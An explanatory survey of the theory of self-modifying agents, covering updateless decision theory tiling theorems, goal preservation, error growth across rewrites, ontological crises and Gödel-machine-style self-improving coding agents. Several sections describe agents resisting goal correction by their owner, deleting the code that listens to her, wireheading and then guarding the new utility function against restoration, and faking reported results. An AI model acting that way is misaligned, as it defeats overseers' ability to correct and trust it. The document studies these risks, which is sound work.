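Under most decision rules, an agent first updates on what it has observed and then chooses. Such an agent may disagree with its earlier self. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying would only lose it $10, so an agent that updates refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. If the same agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay on heads.

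Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this disagreement. The agent asks which response to its situation its prior rates best, and so it pays. There are two versions. Write E for expected utility under the prior:

- UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. For the observation o, it takes the action a with the highest E(utility, given that my response to o is a).
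- UDT 1.1 chooses everything at once. It takes the policy π with the highest E(utility, given that my policy is π).

Dai moved to the second version because the first can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

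Let q be the agent's probability that its other choice is green, and suppose that its present choice gives it no evidence about the other. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above 1/3. If q is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so UDT 1.0 presses red. If it has the same belief on both occasions, it presses red twice and gets $5.

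Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself. Suppose its first choice included a third option, to press green and fix its second response as green. This option is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red, so the agent strictly prefers the rewrite, and UDT 1.0 does not tile here. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent would also press green twice if it weren't told which choice it was making, because a single response would then cover both.

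### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 of *Understanding Trust* states that, given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is that any such policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification and is already among the policies UDT 1.1 considers.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because nobody in the theorem has to trust anyone, since one computation settles every response in advance and leaves the agent no later choice to be uncertain about. The computation is also far too large. If the greenhouse controller has 256 possible readings and ten valve settings, there are 10^256 policies that respond to the latest reading alone. An agent using UDT 1.0 makes 256 separate choices among ten settings, and can make each one when it is needed.

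Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action from that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action, given what the agent believes about its other choices. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good overall as its actual one. By policy coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But the effective policy's action modifies nothing, which contradicts the strict preference.

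The two-button agent with q = 0.2 violates policy coordination. Pressing green twice is worth $10 and the agent's own policy is worth $5, yet on one occasion the agent values pressing green at $2 and pressing red at $4. Assuming policy coordination rules out this example and every other trap of this kind. Demski and colleagues object that, in their own theorem, the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it considers its decisions good.

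### Theorem 3

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will choose. It has five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth as much as its harmless imitation would be if the agent's policy already contained the forced response.
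- Faith in joint argmax: for any two observations, some pair of responses is best. The agent may not know which response that pair prescribes for the second observation. It must still expect at least as much from "whatever the best pair prescribes" as the best pair is in fact worth by its own estimates.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best for the second observation on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
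- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that its response to each observation will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that is.

Let m be a self-modifying action that is available at observation o, and let m̂ be its harmless imitation. The action m changes the response to another observation, o′, to a′. Write E(x; y) for the expected utility given that the agent does x at o and y at o′, and E(x) if only the response to o is given. The proof goes as follows:

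1. E(m) = E(m̂; a′), by fine-grained fairness.
2. E(m̂; a′) is at most the highest value of E(a; a′) for any action a that modifies nothing, because m̂ is one such action.
3. This is at most the value of the best pair, E(a; b), because a′ is one of the candidates for b.
4. This is at most the highest value of E(a; "whatever the best pair prescribes"), by faith in joint argmax.
5. This equals the highest value of E(a; "whatever looks best at o′ on its own"), by action coordination.
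6. This equals the highest value of E(a), by knowledge of decision procedure, because the agent already knows that it will do what looks best.

So m is worth no more than the best action that modifies nothing, and UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The first three steps are about concrete actions. The agent trusts its later self in the fourth step, where it replaces a particular response that it could force with a description of how it will choose.

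The two-button agent fails at the fifth step. Considering the second press on its own, it prefers red, worth $4, to green, worth $2. But the best pair of presses is green and green, worth $10, so preferring red for the second press violates action coordination.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's weaknesses and call their results mathematical sketches. Theorem 3 permits only very limited self-modifications. It covers a change to the agent's response to one reading, whereas replacing the greenhouse controller could change the response to every reading. They expect that later work can relax this limit considerably but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change in any finite time. Their model also assumes that every rewrite is sure to work.

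The assumption of faith in joint argmax is a more serious weakness. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the controller can fix its noon valve setting at 8 a.m. or leave the choice until noon. By its own estimates, the best setting is worth 0.9, but at 8 a.m. it hasn't compared all the settings. The assumption still requires it to value "whatever I choose at noon" at 0.9 or more. If it allows for mistakes and values its noon choice at 0.85, fixing a particular setting worth 0.9 at 8 a.m. looks better than waiting. The theorem therefore follows the Vingean principle in not requiring the agent to predict its later action, but it requires the agent to estimate that action's value as well as if it had predicted it. Demski and colleagues call this almost a violation of the principle.

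The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations, including expectations about expectations. The reflection principle of Christiano et al. offers a way to do this without contradiction, but in practice nobody can compute the probabilities they use.

All three theorems assume that the agent finds the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent, like reflective AIXI, gains nothing from a faster processor. Theorem 3 gives an agent a reason not to interfere with its later choices, but it doesn't help the greenhouse controller decide whether another program would choose better.

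### Reasoners that have not finished thinking

A more realistic theorem would cover agents with computational uncertainty, and Demski and colleagues would like to base it on logical induction. But UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. An agent that always acted on those beliefs would ignore everything it had worked out since.

They illustrate what they want instead with a variation on the coin game. The coin is now biased, with every bias equally likely at first, and the agent sees several trial tosses before the one that counts. If it lands tails, the predictor's payment can depend on the agent in two ways:

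- The predictor considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing these same trial tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses the tosses to estimate the bias, and pays the $10 if the probability of heads is below 10/11. At that probability, a 10/11 chance of losing $10 exactly balances a 1/11 chance of gaining $100.
- The predictor considers everything the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid. UDT 1.1 then pays whatever the trial tosses show, because the coin is fair on average over all the possible biases.

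UDT 1.1 therefore acts on the evidence only when the predictor takes it into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody yet knows which rules for probabilities would guarantee this.

Part of the difficulty is saying what the agent observes when it only thinks. One answer is to count its complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a description of that list is far larger than any sentence the inductor currently assigns a probability, much as a record of the greenhouse controller's full state does not fit into part of its memory. Sam Eisenstat has proposed modifying logical induction to assign probabilities to such large sentences, so that each change of mind counts as ordinary learning from an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this idea, with some further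 rules, would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, though even that theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 text on a personal website that has not been peer reviewed, tries to replace faith in joint argmax with something an agent could learn. Its first step follows from the proof of Theorem 3, which uses the faith assumption only once. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, that error passes to the conclusion unchanged, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the valve example, ε is 0.05.

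The agent then faces the same decision repeatedly and improves its estimates. This setup uses a theory of learning with limited computing power that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. The main claim is that the error, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. Action coordination and knowledge of decision procedure now also allow errors of the same kind instead of requiring certainty, and the text argues that the sum of all the errors still averages out to zero.

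An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making large errors. Suppose the agent misjudges itself badly only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 large errors, one in 1% of rounds, and after a million rounds the share has fallen to 0.1%. A low average error is good enough for a decision the agent can make again the next day, but it offers much less protection if a single error leads to a rewrite that nobody can undo.

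In its basic form, the new argument also has two conditions. What the agent does in one situation must not change the probabilities of its responses in the other, and one action must be best whatever the other response is. The two-button game fails the second condition, because green is better if the other choice is green and red is better if it is red. The text gives two ways to relax these conditions. One limits the guarantee to situations in which the action the agent actually takes is best whatever it does elsewhere, which still excludes the two-button game.

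The other requires the agent to commit to trying every combination of responses repeatedly, but less and less often. In the two-button game, such an agent would discover that pressing green twice pays $10. It can try a response without irreversibly rewriting itself to force that response. But here the agent estimates the value of each pair of responses and chooses both together, which is close to what UDT 1.1 does. An agent that acts only once can't use this method, and the rule that a self-modification changes a single response still applies. A successor that reasons with its own separate set of probabilities remains an open problem.

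### Demski's case for estimates over proofs

Demski said in an online discussion that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look much less suspicious. This complaint has some support, since one proof-based construction relies on a theory that proves ZF inconsistent. He also considers maximising expected utility a better description of how agents behave than acting only on proofs.

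Demski's other reason is that a proof-based agent has to establish a safety condition for every action. He would rather designers prove some safety properties of the whole system, prove that those properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. Probabilistic results suit the last step well. If the controller undervalues its later choice by 0.05, it prefers a rewrite by at most 0.05, whereas a proof with one false premise may guarantee nothing.

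No known probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem prevents an agent from having faith in joint argmax, but nobody has shown that an agent with limited memory and time can have good reasons for that faith. Demski still expects reasoning in the style of Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between agents, which is what Critch used it for with FairBot.

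## When an agent that can rewrite its goals keeps them

The tiling theorems for updateless decision theory address whether an agent would interfere with its own later choices, and they assume its utility function stays fixed. But an agent that can rewrite its program can usually rewrite its utility function too, since that function is part of the program. The greenhouse controller could replace its goal of keeping the temperature in range with an easier one, such as keeping the valve closed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would refuse to do this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the same argument and called the tendency "goal-content integrity".

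### The argument and its premises

An agent that considers a new goal can judge it only by its present goals. If it switches, its later self will work towards something else, and the present goals will probably be achieved less fully. The later self would be satisfied with that result, but the present agent doesn't count that satisfaction. Even without any special attachment to its goals, the agent keeps them because a later self that shares them will go on working to achieve them.

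The argument has five premises:

- The agent foresees how a change of goals would alter its later behaviour.
- It scores that behaviour by the goals it has now.
- It always picks the option with the highest expected score.
- Its goals and the rest of the world respond only to what it does, not to which goals it has.
- Its goals keep a definite meaning as it learns more about the world.

Agents that can read each other's programs may respond to each other's goals as well as their behaviour. Suppose a neighbouring greenhouse shares its spare heat only with controllers that value the plants in both greenhouses. The controller might then keep its own plants warmer by coming to value the plants in both, so changing its goal would serve its present one.

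### Three ways to evaluate a change

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument in their model of self-modification and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores later steps with its present utility function, but assumes that its present program will keep making the choices even if it replaces that program. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the new program to make the choices.

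Suppose in a hard winter the controller keeps the temperature in range for 70 minutes out of 100, for an average utility of 0.7. If it adopted the goal of keeping the valve closed, it would achieve that goal all the time, for a utility of 1.0 under the new goal. The temperature would then stay in range for only 10 minutes out of 100, for a utility of 0.1 under the old one.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
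|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1.0 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Keeps the goal |

A hedonistic agent can do something even simpler and adopt a utility function that scores every situation 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always optimal for such an agent, since no policy can have a higher value. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it rewrite its utility function this way. It then has no reason to play well. It may not care what happens to it, or it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues consider the second outcome the most worrying.

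The ignorant agent has no reason to switch, but also no reason to avoid switching. It might rewrite itself into a program that leaves the valve closed, or damage its own circuits, because it expects to go on acting as before. Designers can easily build such an agent by accident. An agent will typically value the future this way if its model of the world leaves out any effect of its actions on itself, as AIXI's does.

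### The theorem for realistic agents

Let u₁ be the agent's first utility function and π₁ its first program, and let πₜ be the program in force at step t. Write Q₁(h, a) for the expected discounted utility, scored by u₁, of taking action a after history h, with the effects of a on later programs included. The theorem assumes that π₁ is optimal by this measure and that neither u₁ nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on modifications. Then at every step, for the history h that the agent has reached,

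Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Whichever program the agent is running, its next action is as good by the original standard as the action the original program would have taken.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose a new program would act worse than π₁ after some possible observation. Keeping π₁ would do strictly better after that observation and at least as well after every other one. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so the new program has a lower expected value and an optimal agent will not adopt it.

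The theorem allows harmless changes. The controller may switch to a faster program that makes equally good choices. It may halve all its utilities, which changes its utility function but none of its decisions. A later program may contain bad instructions for situations it never brings about, such as what to do after opening a window it always leaves shut.

Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because its value function is the expected utility measured by the original standard. Their theorem also shows that the later programs stay as good as the first, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had to assume that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. He saw no reason for an agent to take the trouble to modify itself without improving.

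Hibbard's proof considers a policy that, after every history, picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. If another policy did strictly better, its advantage would have to show up after some later history. This is a contradiction, because the original policy would already have picked the best pair there. The proof also requires a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. He concludes that such an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discount factor.

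Much of the protection comes from the rule that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. In the greenhouse example, an ignorant agent values both options at 0.7, so it stays as it is. But if the new program came with a better temperature sensor, the agent would count the sensor's benefit, miss the harm of the new goal, and switch.

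Both proofs assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues call learning about these consequences an important next step. Until a theory covers that learning, we can conclude little from the theorem about the faster program in the controller's storage. The controller can refuse a goal that it recognises as worse, but it has no general way to determine a program's goal from its text.

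### Errors that grow with each rewrite

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. They consider four imperfections. An agent may accept an action slightly worse than the best one, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the next observation, or discount the future too steeply. For each, they work out how much utility the agent can lose from some later step onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve from there.

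The table gives their bounds for an error of size ε, with values for ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Utility is at most 1 per step, so an agent's total discounted utility from any step onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from step t onwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts actions up to ε worse than the best | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.93 at step 44, 10 from step 67 |
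| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |

The damage can grow exponentially only when the agent tolerates slightly worse actions. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 at step 1 can therefore accept a plan that will lose about 0.93 (0.01/0.9^43) at step 44.

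Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of programs that comes close to this bound. Each program names the next as its replacement. For the numbers above, the first 66 programs would run the greenhouse perfectly, and every later one would leave the valve closed. Judged from step 1, the total loss is 0.9^66 × 10, which is just under 0.01, so the agent may accept the chain. Judged from step 67, the loss is 10, the largest possible.

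An agent that cannot rewrite itself and applies the same tolerance at every step would not do this. Leaving the valve closed at step 67 would mean accepting a loss of 10, far more than the tolerance of 0.01. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can hand control to a program that no longer applies the test.

The bound also limits only the average loss over what the agent might observe. Suppose a warning light comes on at the first step with probability 0.001, and a rewrite ruins everything afterwards if the light comes on but does no harm otherwise. Before the agent sees the light, the expected loss from the rewrite is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. The agent may therefore accept the rewrite, even though the loss is 9 if the light comes on.

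The other imperfections do no more damage with self-modification than without it. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals will refuse any change that looks worse to it, so its error stays the same size. But that error can be large from the start, especially if the agent is impatient. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9, and it can choose either full utility for only the first seven steps or full utility for only the steps after them. At 0.9 the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. At 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. For these two discount factors, Tětek and colleagues bound the loss at about 87 out of a possible 100.

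How much the exponential growth matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about later steps, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standard. But they may discount only because the distant future is too hard to compute, and still want the greenhouse to work next year. A weaker discount slows the growth. With γ = 0.99, a tolerated loss of 0.01 doesn't allow a loss of 1 until about step 460.

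These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. In their chain of programs, the agent gains nothing by planning the plants' ruin, but its tolerance allows the plan. An agent whose errors were random and usually tiny might behave much better, and they call for an analysis of such agents. How far working systems drift has to be measured. Telling the agent about its own tolerance may not help, because its reasoning about that tolerance is subject to the same errors.

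### Goals that depend on a changing model

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues and of Hibbard treat a utility function as a fixed rule for scoring histories. If the rule depends only on actions and observations, its meaning never changes, because a thermometer reading of 21 degrees remains a reading of 21 degrees whatever the agent learns about air. But such a rule gives the agent a reason to tamper with its observations. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic chess program might alter the chessboard software to report wins the program had not earned. Keeping its utility function does not prevent this, since that function would give the false reports a high score.

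Hibbard's remedy, which his self-modeling agent uses, is to score the world as the learned model describes it. In one of his small examples, an agent guesses the next value of an on-off variable that it normally observes, and earns 1 point for each correct guess. The variable stays the same for four steps and then takes a random value. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it switched on a device that let it set its own observations, it would be guessing blindly and would average 0.5, so its goal gives it a reason to keep its observations accurate. It would not have this reason in a world without chance, because once it had learned the model, it could predict the variable without observing it.

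The drawback of this remedy is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designers supply descriptions, photographs and so on, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches them. It may find no match, or several. The match may also change as the agent keeps learning, so that the same text refers to something else. In that case the agent has not rewritten anything, and neither theorem applies.

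Peter de Blanc described the more drastic case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states that its model uses. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not include the things the agent's goal refers to.

Suppose the controller's first model gives the greenhouse a single air temperature, which is cold, in range or hot, and its utility function assigns 1 to "in range". The controller then learns a better model with separate temperatures near the floor and under the roof. The new model has nine states. In one of them, the air is in range near the floor but hot under the roof, and the old utility function is undefined for this state.

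The goal-preservation argument cannot settle the question because it depends on the agent judging the options by its present utility function, which does not apply to the futures that the new model describes. The controller could keep planning with the old model, but it would then predict the temperature less accurately.

De Blanc proposes finding translations between the states of the two models that make their predictions match as closely as possible, then using these to transfer the utilities from the old model to the new one. If the new state "floor in range, roof hot" behaves like a mixture of three parts "in range" and one part "hot", it gets a score of 0.75. This is a definite answer, but it depends on how the states behave, not on why anyone wanted the greenhouse warm. If the plants all grow near the floor, their owner would give that state a score of 1.

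Even without a crisis, an agent that computes utilities from a learned model pursues only an approximation of what its designers intended, as Hibbard warned about his self-modeling agent. An agent that preserves its utility function preserves the procedure for computing utilities, but whether the results match the designers' intent depends on how well the model stays accurate as the world changes.

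### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent therefore has to keep learning to pursue its goal well, and self-modification can undermine learning too. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) studies an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility on its current evidence. The paper's term for the conflict between such gains and the conditions for learning is the "utility-learning tension".

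The example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by checking whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the family of all such rules can label d + 1 different points in every possible way, but not d + 2. The number d + 1 is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity to fit data, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. If the greenhouse controller learns from 20 different temperature readings whether a frost will follow, a polynomial of degree 19 will fit the record perfectly even if half the entries are wrong, so the fit is no evidence that the rule will predict the next frost.

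Raising the degree by 1 can improve the fit each time, so an agent that judges changes by their immediate benefit may keep raising it. Wang and colleagues prove when such changes preserve the guarantee that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably find a rule almost as good as the best in its family, whatever the source of the examples. The guarantee holds if and only if the combined family of all the rules the agent could reach by modifying itself has a limited capacity. Limiting each family separately is not enough. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a long series of such families can together contain every possible rule.

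In a finite universe, capacity is always limited. A controller with one kilobyte of memory can hold at most 2^8192 different rules, so their VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is at most 8,192. But the data needed grows with capacity. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error due to limited data is about √(K/m) for capacity K and m examples. For an error of 0.1, this controller would need about 819,000 independent examples, or more than a year and a half of readings at one a minute. The guarantee holds in principle but is of little use to a controller that has been running for a month.

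Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates, both of which a change must pass:

- On separate validation data, which the agent has not trained on, the new rule's error must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the possible error in each measurement, and τ is the real improvement the designers require.
- The capacity of the new family must not exceed a limit K(m), which may rise as the number of examples m grows.

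If the measurements are accurate to within 0.02 and τ is 0.01, a change is accepted only if it lowers the error on the validation data by at least 0.05. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least 0.01, so an agent that starts with an error of 0.30, when the best possible is 0.10, can accept at most 20 changes. Wang and colleagues suggest a capacity limit proportional to √m, where m is the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data allows ten times the capacity.

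In one experiment, a learner whose capacity grew without limit ended with a loss of 0.409 on test data, compared with 0.350 for one with a capacity limit. The paper reports this as a 17% improvement, using the lower figure as the base, but the reduction from the higher figure is about 14%. A second experiment kept the family of rules fixed and let the learner change how it trained. One version stopped when the sum of its training steps reached a preset limit, and its results on new data stayed close to its results on the training data. The version that kept training developed a larger, lasting gap between the two.

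Critics can point out that modern neural networks often predict well despite their enormous capacity. Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may do well, but that risk accumulates in an agent that expands itself hundreds of times. The experiments are consistent with this, though a difference of 0.059 in one comparison is modest support. The theorem shows only that the guarantee disappears when capacity is unlimited, and an agent without a guarantee may still learn well on the data it encounters.

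The agent in this model never changes its utility function, so it keeps its goal in the sense of the earlier theorems. It goes wrong because it considers only the immediate gain. A realistic agent that foresaw losing its ability to learn would weigh that loss and might refuse the change. But foreseeing it requires accurate beliefs about its own future learning, which the agent has to form from the same limited evidence.

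### The same argument protects a mistaken goal

The goal-preservation argument applies whether or not the goal is a good one. Suppose the owner set the controller's temperature range for tomatoes but now grows orchids and wants to replace the old range with a new one. By the old standard, keeping the old range is worth 0.7 and adopting the new one 0.1, so a realistic agent would decline the change, just as it declined to keep the valve closed. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents. Their model includes only changes the agent makes itself, but the same comparison gives the agent a reason to stop the owner from making the change, if it can.

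An ignorant agent is easy to correct because it expects to go on choosing in the same way after its goals are changed, so it sees no reason to prevent the change. Langlois and Everitt found the same advantage in agents that ignore interference with their actions. But this ignorance also makes the agent careless with its own code.

Another approach is to build the agent to learn its goal, but some ways of learning give it a reason to stop. Suppose the controller thinks it 60% likely that the owner cares about warmth and 40% likely that she cares about humidity, and it can provide only one of them. Tomorrow she will say which she cares about. If the controller's present utility function is a fixed mixture, 0.6 times warmth plus 0.4 times humidity, then heating always scores 0.6. Listening to her leads to heating with probability 0.6 and misting with probability 0.4, which scores 0.6 × 0.6 +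 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The controller would therefore score higher by its present utility function if it deleted the part of its program that listens. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem in any design where learning replaces the utility function.

The computer scientist Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to give the agent a set of possible utility functions and to weight each by its probability given the whole history. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that this amounts to a single utility function that never changes. That function now scores a history that includes the owner's statement. Listening to her is worth 1, because the controller will provide whatever she asks for, and ignoring her is still worth 0.6. The argument for preserving goals then implies that the controller will keep the rule by which it learns from her, which benefits her. It would equally keep a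 faulty rule, such as one that assumes the first person to speak is the owner.

Realistic agents may also remove habits that their designers want them to keep. Everitt and colleagues give exploration as an example. An agent that sometimes acts at random learns more about the world, but each random action lowers its expected utility according to its current beliefs. AIQI's guarantee, for instance, depends on such actions. A realistic agent with the same habit might delete it and never discover that its beliefs were wrong.

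Correction can fail even if the agent does not resist it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity condition to safety training, human feedback and similar measures because the agent has to learn from all of them. If the agent's changes have expanded its capacity too far, a limited number of corrections no longer carries over to new cases. Suppose the owner corrects the controller on ten cold nights. A controller with a modest family of rules has to change its general behaviour to fit those ten cases, but one with an enormous family can store ten exceptions and treat the eleventh cold night as it did before.

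## Testing successors instead of proving them safe

Agents that rewrite their own code already exist, and they choose between versions by running them on test problems. The best known are named after the design in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), a program that can replace any part of itself, but only after proving that the replacement raises its expected utility.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine divides its computing time between two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. Both sit in memory that the machine can overwrite. The searcher works in a formal theory whose axioms describe:

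- how each instruction changes the contents of the memory
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher
- what the designers know about the environment, including its probabilities
- rewards, costs and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own text. The searcher can also read part of the memory and add the contents to a proof, with a time stamp. It has to skip any cells that change while it reads them, such as the pointer to the current instruction.

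The searcher produces pairs of a new program and a proof. It looks for a proof that ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new program at a certain time has a higher expected utility than keeping the present one. If that time has not passed, the machine then switches. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Before a Gödel machine installs a rewrite, it must prove that installing it is better than carrying on, which includes searching for a better rewrite. This statement is the target theorem. Suppose the greenhouse controller is a Gödel machine and finds a rewrite that would keep the temperature in range for 92 minutes out of 100 instead of 90. If another day's search is likely to find one that achieves 99, and installing the first would end the search, then the target theorem for the first is false. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine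 never installs a rewrite when waiting for another would be better. His proof assumes that the machine's formal theory is consistent, but the argument needs it to be sound.

The same rule protects the machine's goals. The machine may change its utility function only if it proves that the change is an improvement according to the old function. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would judge the change in much the same way.

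Such proofs are hard to find. Some improvements have no proof in the machine's theory, and the Löbian obstacle makes it hard to approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same theory. Many rewrites also depend on facts about the world that the available axioms don't settle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an agent that writes software. A tool designed for a different setup may confuse the language model that has to use it, even if the tool sounds useful.

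The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a program of 25 instructions gets 16^(−25) of the time. The machine may therefore take about 10^30 times as long to find a proof as that program needs to write it. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. A rewrite could reduce the factor, but the machine would first have to find a proof for it.

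Schmidhuber answers that the machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, without computing either. If a rewrite takes a moment and doubles a subroutine's speed for the rest of the machine's long life, a short proof may be enough. He adds that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often try out improvements and adopt them without proof.

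Programs were testing changes to themselves before the Gödel machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Eurisko, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb but relied heavily on its user to discard the bad ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group automated this step with the "success-story algorithm". A self-modifying learner periodically checked whether it had earned reward faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this test.

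### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues keep the self-rewriting and drop the proof. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a software task to a language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, but the agent can change the code around it, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. Each round has four steps:

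1. The system picks a parent from an archive of working versions. It favours versions with high scores and few children, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs serve as the basis for proposing one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of test tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

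The archive limits the damage from a bad rewrite, because the older versions remain available. It also allows changes that lower the score at first but lead to better versions later. In one run, the line that led to the best version fell below its parent's score at rounds 4 and 56, then went on to outscore every earlier version. The greenhouse controller has no such archive while it runs the valve, and a failed trial could kill the plants.

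Zhang and colleagues published their results in May 2025. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, o3-mini attempted the tasks and the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best versions now edited parts of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and made several attempts before having a model choose among them.

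Two simplified versions of the system did worse. One used the original agent to make every change, and its gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one poor change made later improvements harder.

Choosing the best of many versions favours lucky ones. The best version scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so about 30% of the apparent gain disappeared. The system tested the leading versions on 200 SWE-bench tasks, where chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 points, far less than the reported gain of 30 points.

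Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best version solved 59.5%. The version developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's share. The version developed on Polyglot showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

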